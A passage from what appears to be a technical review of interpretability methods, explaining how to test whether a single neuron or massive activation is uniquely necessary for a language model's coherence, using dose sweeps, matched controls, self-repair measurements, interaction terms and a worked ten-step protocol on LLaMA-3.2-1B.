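A bend in the curve may not show up in multiple-choice accuracy even when perplexity exaggerates it. When Subramanian and colleagues deleted the super weights of two OLMo models, the loss rose by a similar amount in both. They also measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions.

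| Model | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) | Accuracy on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 13.09 → 47,951 | 8.2 | 60.7% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 9.59 → 42,024 | 8.4 | 73.3% → 60.5% |

OLMo-1B's accuracy collapsed, while OLMo-7B's fell by less than a fifth. A sweep that measured only accuracy could miss the point at which OLMo-7B stops writing coherently.

### Any direction ruins the text if the push is strong enough

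Even when a careful sweep finds a sharp collapse, the channel may have no special role. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, worked out how far a researcher can push the residual stream in one direction before the text breaks down. The push adds t · v to a token's vector r, where v is the output vector of one hidden unit. The two vectors are usually almost at right angles, so they form the short sides of a right triangle, and the angle between the new vector and v follows from their lengths:

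cos θ = g / √(1 + g²), with g = t / B and B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

Liu calls B the coherence budget. At t = B, the push is as long as the original vector, and the sum points halfway between the two directions. The cosine between the sum and v is 0.10 when g is 0.1, 0.71 when g is 1, and 0.95 when g is 3. Normalisation removes the extra length before the next block, so as g increases, the block receives less of the original vector and more of v.

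Liu pushed along the output vectors of randomly chosen neurons, 24 per model in the main test, to find where the text breaks down. The text counted as collapsed once fewer than about 30 percent of its two-word sequences were distinct. The average collapse came at a different multiple of the budget in each model.

| Model | Average push at collapse, in budgets | Cosine at that push |
|---|---|---|
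| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 0.81 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 |

The transition was sharp even though Liu picked the neurons at random, so a sharp transition at a high dose is normal for an arbitrary neuron. The budget predicts the dose less well for individual neurons. Within Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it explains only 40 percent of the variation. The measure detects repetition, so a jumble of different words could pass as coherent.

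Gemma-3-4B collapses much earlier, probably because nearly all the length of its residual vector lies in a single dimension. A push that is small compared with the whole vector can then be large compared with its components in the other dimensions. But concentration doesn't fully explain the differences between models, because Phi-3.5-mini withstands nearly as strong a push as most of the others even though its vector is fairly concentrated, with most of its length in the equivalent of about five dimensions.

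Steering experiments with deliberately chosen directions show a similar loss of coherence. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering strengths from 1 to 20 along directions for different personality traits. As strength increased, the intended trait became stronger and then weaker, while coherence fell sharply and steadily towards zero for every type of persona.

Spike tokens make it easy to misjudge the size of a push. When a researcher changes one residual channel, v has length 1, so the budget equals the length of the token's vector. In LLaMA-2-7B, a first token with massive activations of 2,622 and 1,547 has a vector of length about 3,000. If an ordinary token holds 0.2 in every channel, its vector has length about 13. Adding 20 to channel 2533 at every token is a push of 0.007 budgets at the first token and 1.6 budgets at an ordinary one. A push of 1.6 budgets at the ordinary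 tokens is enough to ruin the text in several of Liu's models, whichever channel the researcher changes.

A sweep can also miss a collapse if the intervention never reaches the intended dose. Gemma-2 and Gemma-3 normalise the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream. In these models, Liu found that setting a neuron's value as high as possible never raised the cosine above 0.19, and the text stayed coherent. Adding the neuron's output direction straight to the residual stream avoids that limit.

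### What a real threshold requires

A sweep is good evidence for a threshold if it meets three conditions:

1. A continuous measure, such as mean loss, changes steeply at closely spaced doses, and the change comes at about the same dose on different prompts.
2. The change lies within the range of values that the channel takes at that kind of token in normal use.
3. Control channels show no such change when the researcher pushes them by the same number of budgets, at the same layer and token.

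How steep the curve must be to show a gate is a matter of convention. One reasonable rule is that at least half of the total rise in loss should occur within a tenth of the channel's natural range. For channel 894, that range is about −1 to 9, so at least half of the rise would have to occur within about one unit. Mao and colleagues found a steep change using a continuous measure, but the change was in attention rather than loss and occurred below that range. They also did not sweep a control channel. A new sweep could cover −1 to 9 in steps of 0.5, recording the largest activation, the sink score and the loss on the rest of the text at each step.

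For massive activations, the natural range depends on the claim being tested. In LLaMA-2-7B, channel 2533 is about 0.2 at an ordinary token and averages 2,557 at the first token. A threshold at 500 would show that later blocks respond differently to spike tokens and ordinary tokens, but it could not separate coherent texts from incoherent ones, because practically every first token is far above it. A threshold that separated them would have to lie within the range of first-token values, mostly between about 2,130 and 2,980 (three standard deviations either side of the average). A threshold in that range is unlikely, because Sun and colleagues (2024) found that replacing these values with their average did no harm.

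## Which controls show that one neuron is uniquely necessary, and how should the full test run?

A sweep can show that a model fails when one channel drops below some level, but lowering other channels might have the same effect. Calling the channel uniquely necessary is therefore also a claim about every comparable part of the model. To support it, a researcher needs controls that had a fair chance of causing a collapse too, and a way to find components that can replace each other.

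### Which components to compare with the suspect

Researchers often use randomly chosen channels or neurons as controls, but zeroing an ordinary value is a far smaller change than zeroing a massive activation. The table lists stricter controls.

| Control | What the researcher changes | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Next-largest channels | The other large values at the same layer and token | Losing any very large value breaks the model |
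| Output-matched units | Hidden units in the same block that add a vector of about the same length | Losing any contribution of that length breaks the model |
| Random directions | The token's whole vector, by an equal amount | Any change of that size breaks the model |
| Relocated value | The large value goes into another channel, and the suspect gets an ordinary value | The model needs a large value, but in no particular channel |
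| Equally selected units | The winners of the same search in another layer or for another task | The search finds damaging units wherever it looks |

The researcher matches hidden units on output by multiplying the size of each unit's value by the length of its W_down column. A unit with a value of 240 and a column of length 0.5 adds a vector of length 120, and so does a unit with a value of 60 and a column of length 2.

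A massive activation may have no well-matched controls. The first token of LLaMA-2-7B has only two enormous values, averaging 2,557 in channel 2533 and −1,507 in channel 1415. That leaves only one other large channel as a control, so the researcher also needs to test random directions.

"Equal size" should refer to the angle the vector turns, because normalisation removes differences in length before the next block. Zeroing the value of 2,557 turns the first token's vector by about 60 degrees, while adding a random vector of length 2,557 turns it by about 41 degrees. To reach 60 degrees, the random vector needs a length of about 5,000, or 1.7 times the length of the original vector. Random vectors of about that size ruined the text in most of Liu's models, so this control could well cause a collapse too. If it did, the collapse after zeroing channel 2533 would be weak evidence that this channel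 is special.

Moving the value of 2,557 to another channel, such as channel 100, is a useful additional control because it leaves the normalisation divisor unchanged. If the text stays coherent, coherence depends on the value's size and not its channel. If the text becomes incoherent, either the original channel matters or a spike in channel 100 disrupts the model. Repeating the test with several different channels helps to separate these two explanations.

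Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used controls selected the same way as the units being tested. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, they picked the 0.1 percent of hidden units that seemed most important, then replaced those units' values while the model worked on a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percent on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 percent when they didn't. Neither size nor selection explains the difference, because all the groups were the same size and were selected the same way.

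Removing the units chosen for language tasks lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4 percent, and on the other domains by less than 0.5 percent. In the texts that Han and colleagues inspected, the reasoning was still mostly correct, but there were mistakes in grammar and word forms. Removing units that matter for language can therefore damage a text without turning it into gibberish.

When testing a set of components, the researcher can search for similar sets to use as controls. Gong and colleagues removed three attention heads from GPT-2 small to find the heads that back them up. To check whether any equally damaging removal would have exposed the same backups, they drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the original set in damage, shift of the output and depth. Their score ranked a known backup above another head about 94 percent of the time with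 the original set removed, but only about 40 percent of the time with the matched sets, which is no better than guessing.

The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. If b of m random controls do at least as much damage as a suspect chosen beforehand, the probability of a result this extreme by chance is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + m)

Even if the suspect neuron does the most damage, the p-value cannot fall below 9 percent with ten controls, but it can reach 1 percent with 99. Qin and colleagues averaged ten random draws in their comparison of search methods. An average can also hide a single control that causes a collapse, which would be enough to refute uniqueness, so a paper should report the most damaging control as well as the average.

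### Why the worst of thousands of neurons always looks special

Suppose that removing any one of 2,048 channels raises the loss by 0.10 nats, and that measuring this on a few texts adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The largest of the 2,048 measurements will typically be about 0.27 nats. A researcher who reports that channel will appear to have found a neuron with nearly three times the average effect, although all the channels have the same effect. On new texts, its measured effect will usually fall back to around 0.10 nats.

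Many searches rank neurons by their gradient, which predicts how much a small change in each one will change the output. Even in a network with random weights, such a search would find a small set of neurons with unusually large effects. The ratio of their effects to those of randomly chosen neurons will almost always be large, so it is weak evidence that the model relies on a special mechanism. It is more informative to name one neuron and predict what will happen on prompts not used in the search.

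Choosing the candidate neuron on one set of texts and measuring its effect on another corrects for measurement error. The same separation applies to every choice that could favour the candidate. A researcher who tries 16 layers, three token positions and five replacement values has 240 versions of the experiment, and the largest effect among them will be partly luck. Roh and colleagues, for example, measured a smaller effect when they chose the channel on separate questions.

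Neurons also differ in their true effects, so one will rank first even on new texts. Suppose removing each of three channels on its own raises the loss by 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8 nats. Testing on new texts would confirm the 3.0, but that channel would not be uniquely necessary, because removing either of the others raises the loss almost as much. The researcher must therefore compare the top channel with a runner-up that has gone through the same search and the same second measurement.

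### How other parts of the model hide a deletion

A model can also lose an important component with little visible damage, because later layers compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a seven-billion-weight model and 1,209 factual prompts, such as a request for the sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer added to the score of the model's original answer.

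When McGrath and colleagues ablated a middle layer, the later layers together made up for about 70 percent of the drop in the answer's score. Part of this came from a later attention layer that raised the answer's score more than before. The rest came from late feed-forward blocks that normally reduce the leading answer's score and now reduced it less. The model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network, so dropout didn't cause this redundancy. McGrath and colleagues warn that a weak effect after an ablation doesn't show that the component is unimportant.

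*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures the compensation for a single attention head by subtraction:

self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct contribution to that score

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's score and removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, the model has repaired the other 0.3. Across a million tokens of ordinary text, the repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the score. Changes in the final normalisation may account for around 30 percent of the repair.

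Researchers can directly measure what compensation hides by preventing it. When Gong and colleagues removed their three heads, the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names fell by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the three heads while holding the eight backups at their intact-model values, and the gap fell by another 0.57. The total drop was 0.85, about three times the drop from removing the three heads alone.

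The same method works for a massive activation. The researcher zeroes the channel, then holds each later block's output in that channel at its value from the intact run, so that no later block can restore the missing value.

It is less clear whether backups are really inactive until a component fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation is already present in the intact model. They asked four models whether statements were true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one hidden unit accounted for 52.7 percent of the model's preference for the correct verdict. Other components pushed towards the wrong verdict, and the strength of their push depended on that unit's signal. They describe the contribution of such a component by a straight line:

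contribution = own + γ · λ

Here λ is 1 when the main unit has its usual value, 0 when its value is halfway between those for the true and false statements, and −1 when it has the value for the opposite statement. The slope γ is negative for a component that opposes the main unit. With an own term of 0.2 and a slope of −0.5 (invented numbers), the contribution is −0.3 in the intact model and 0.2 at λ = 0. A researcher who compared only those two points might conclude that a backup had switched on. But at λ = 0.5 the contribution is −0.05, which lies on the straight line between them. A backup that switches on only when the signal falls below some level would stay at −0.3 until then.

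Of 81 components that the main units could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main units. The fitted lines also predicted the contributions at intermediate values left out of the fit. This supports Ahmad and colleagues' account for one-word verdicts, but they leave open whether it applies to longer text. On either account, later components mask part of the damage.

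If a model still writes well without a component, that component is not necessary on its own, even if other components are compensating for its loss. It may still be important, because it could belong to a group that the model cannot write well without.

### Removing two components together

To find such a group, the researcher removes two components separately and then together. The losses in this example are invented.

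| Run | Mean loss (nats) | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.0 | |
| Without A | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Without B | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Without A and B | 7.5 | 5.5 |

If the two effects simply added up, the loss without both would be 2.2. The interaction is the difference between the measured loss and that prediction:

interaction = loss without both − loss without A − loss without B + intact loss

= 7.5 − 2.1 − 2.1 + 2.0 = 5.3

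Here A and B are jointly necessary, but neither is necessary alone. If A and B are instead links in one chain, removing either or both could raise the loss to 7.5, for an interaction of −5.5. Each is then necessary, but neither is uniquely necessary. An interaction near zero means the two effects are independent.

The calculation has to use loss rather than perplexity. If the losses are 2.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 4.0, the effects add up exactly and the interaction is zero. The corresponding perplexities are 7.4, 20.1, 20.1 and 54.6, and the same formula gives an interaction of 21.8, which comes only from taking the exponential of the loss.

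A positive interaction can also arise when A and B are unrelated, because the model tolerates one disturbance but not two. To check this, the researcher pairs A with an unrelated component C that does as much damage alone as B. If removing A and C together also raises the loss to 7.5, the model is fragile in general, and B is not a specific backup for A.

Small interactions can be mostly noise. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured interactions for 184 pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs in Qwen3-4B, using 16 prompts. The sum of the interactions on each prompt correlated only weakly with the error they were supposed to explain (0.20 and 0.18). A researcher should compute the interaction on each of several hundred passages, average the results, and compare the average with that for random pairs.

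### Groups of more than two

Testing pairs can fail when the group contains more than two neurons. Qin and colleagues zeroed every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which collapses only when it loses all four. We can calculate from their perplexities how much of the damage comes from interactions of each size. For example, the interaction of three neurons is their joint effect minus their three individual effects and three pair interactions.

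| Source of the damage | Number of terms | Total rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 4 | 0.09 |
| Pairs | 6 | 0.18 |
| Groups of three | 4 | 0.49 |
| All four together | 1 | 10.63 |
| Sum | 15 | 11.39 |

More than 90 percent of the damage appears only when all four neurons are removed. No pair has an interaction above 0.04 nats, so a researcher who tested only single neurons and pairs would find almost nothing.

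Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because six components have 64 subsets, ten have 1,024 and 20 have more than a million. Gong and colleagues use a method that needs fewer measurements. They remove the suspected components, measure every other component again and look for those whose effect has grown. Each candidate needs only two measurements, one with the suspected components present and one without them. The growth includes every interaction between the candidate and the removed set, whatever its size. In GPT-2 small, a score based on this growth ranked a true backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a score based on single ablations.

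The method has to start with the right set of neurons. If the researcher removes only one of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, none of the other three will stand out on its own. A practical alternative is to keep removing the strongest candidates until the model collapses, then restore them in different combinations.

Removing more components doesn't always do more damage. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) overwrote the 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that earlier work had linked to naming the right person. This reduced the model's preference for the right name by about 4.7. Overwriting all 144 heads reduced it by only 3.68, so some of the other heads must lower that preference once the 26 are overwritten. A mild effect from removing many components therefore doesn't prove that removing a smaller group of them would be harmless.

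### Keeping or restoring one member

After finding a group whose removal causes a collapse, the researcher next tests whether any single member can prevent it. The researcher can remove every member except one and let that one compute its value as usual, or remove the whole group and paste in one member's value from the intact run.

The two methods differ when one member depends on another. In the chain that produces the spike in LLaMA-2-7B, hidden unit 7890 writes into channel 2533. If the researcher removes the unit but lets the channel compute its own value, much of the spike may still be missing. Pasting in the spike from the intact run tests whether the spike itself is enough to repair the text. Yu and colleagues used this second method when they restored the massive activation after deleting the super weight.

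Shilov and colleagues used the first method on the six hidden units in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They deleted nearly all the other hidden units in the same six layers, then tried all 64 ways of keeping or removing the six. With any one of the six missing, the divergence from the intact model's predictions was only 0.06 to 0.07. Removing two particular units raised it to 0.65, and removing a third as well raised it to 2.20. Shilov and colleagues compare the group to a vote in which the units have unequal influence but can partly replace each other.

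Removing and restoring can also produce different rankings of the same components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two methods for the attention heads of GPT-2 medium on the task of naming the right person, and the rank correlation was only 0.15 (1 would mean identical rankings). The rankings differed because removing a head also removes its interactions with the rest of the model, while restoring it in a run on an altered prompt leaves those interactions out. The two methods agreed much better for prompts that differed by a single word, with a correlation as high as 0.996 on one grammar task. Claiming that a neuron is both necessary and sufficient therefore requires both experiments.

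### A complete test on a small model

LLaMA-3.2-1B is a good model for a full test. It has 16 layers, each with 8,192 hidden units, and runs on a single graphics processor. It also has an obvious candidate neuron, hidden unit 1417 in block 1 (counting from zero), which Mao and colleagues identified as the main source of the model's massive activations. The numbers below are conventions, and another researcher could reasonably change them, as long as they do so before seeing the results.

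1. State the claim and the collapse criterion. The claim could be: "Setting hidden unit 1417 in block 1 to zero at every token makes LLaMA-3.2-1B incoherent, and no other single component does." Collapse has the same two-part definition as before, including the threshold of 2.3 nats. For uniqueness, require also that no other component does more than half as much damage, so that 2.4 nats against 2.2 doesn't count.

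2. Split the texts. Use 20 passages of 256 tokens for the search, and keep 1,000 other passages and 200 prompts for the final measurements.

3. Locate the candidates. A model this small allows a researcher to zero every hidden unit in turn, instead of relying on activation size. There are 131,072 of them. A run costs about two arithmetic operations per weight and token, so the scan takes roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, or under five hours on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ per second. Do the same for the 2,048 output channels of each feed-forward block, which adds a little over an hour. Most of Qin and colleagues' critical neurons are of this second kind.

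4. Choose the controls. Take the 20 units with the next-largest values at the first token of the same block, the 100 units that come closest in output length, and 100 random directions that turn the first token's vector by the same angle. Add the most damaging unit from each of the other 15 layers. Then measure the suspect and all the controls on the 1,000 new passages.

5. Vary the replacement. Set the unit to zero, to its average at other first tokens, and to its value at the first token of another text. For ordinary components the choice may matter little. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the accuracy lost under zero and mean ablation of whole circuits and found correlations between 0.90 and 0.97. A collapse with zero but not with the average would therefore be a distinctive result.

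6. Freeze normalisation. Repeat the zero ablation with the divisors from the intact run at all 29 later normalisation steps, and once more with the original attention shares. These runs show how the damage spreads, but they don't decide whether the unit is necessary.

7. Sweep the dose. Multiply the unit's value by factors from 1 down to 0 in steps of 0.05, and record the largest activation, the attention on the first token and the loss each time. Apply the criteria for a threshold only if the claim includes one.

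8. Remove pairs and groups. Zero the suspect, repeat the scan, and list the components whose effect has grown. If the suspect alone causes no collapse, continue to remove the strongest candidates until the model does collapse. Then test all 1,024 subsets of the ten strongest, including the runs that keep or restore only one.

9. Judge free text. Let the intact model, the ablated model and the models with the strongest controls each continue the 200 prompts for 200 tokens, at a temperature between 0.7 and 1. Start with an empty cache and keep the ablation on while the model reads the prompt. Shuffle the texts and give them to judges who don't know which model wrote which. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two models is at most about 5 points, so a difference of 50 points would be unmistakable.

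10. Repeat the test. New prompts should cover several kinds of text, such as stories, code, dialogue and other languages, and each prompt needs several random seeds. To check whether training seeds matter, use a family such as Pythia, which exists in versions that differ only in their seed. Repeat the search for each model instead of copying the index.

The last step is to test other model families, because a collapse in one model supports a claim only about that model. A claim about language models in general needs the same result in several families, including ones such as Gemma-2 and OLMo-2, which seem to depend less on massive activations.

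If the controls in step 4 also cause collapses, they need an extra check, because another link in the same chain, such as the channel that triggers unit 1417, might be just as necessary as the unit. The negative interaction would reveal this, and the conclusion should then be that the model needs the chain.

### How to interpret the results

Some results fit no simple verdict. If ablating a unit raises the loss by 1.4 nats, a paper should report that the unit clearly matters but that ablating it doesn't cause a collapse. A component can also fit two verdicts at once, such as being uniquely necessary and being necessary only as a constant.

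| Pattern of results | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Zeroing the suspect alone causes a collapse on new texts. No other single component does more than half as much damage, and equally large changes in random directions leave the text coherent. | Uniquely necessary in this model |
| Zeroing the suspect alone does little, and so does zeroing each of its partners. Zeroing all of them causes a collapse, while unrelated groups with equal individual effects do not. | Jointly necessary |
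| Zeroing the suspect causes a collapse, but its average at the same kind of token leaves the text intact. | Necessary as a constant |
| Zeroing the suspect causes a collapse, but so do equally large changes in random directions. | Damaged by the intervention, with no evidence of a special role |
| The suspect has an extreme value, but the text stays coherent without it. This holds when the researcher stops later layers from rebuilding the value and removes the likely backups as well. | Merely large |
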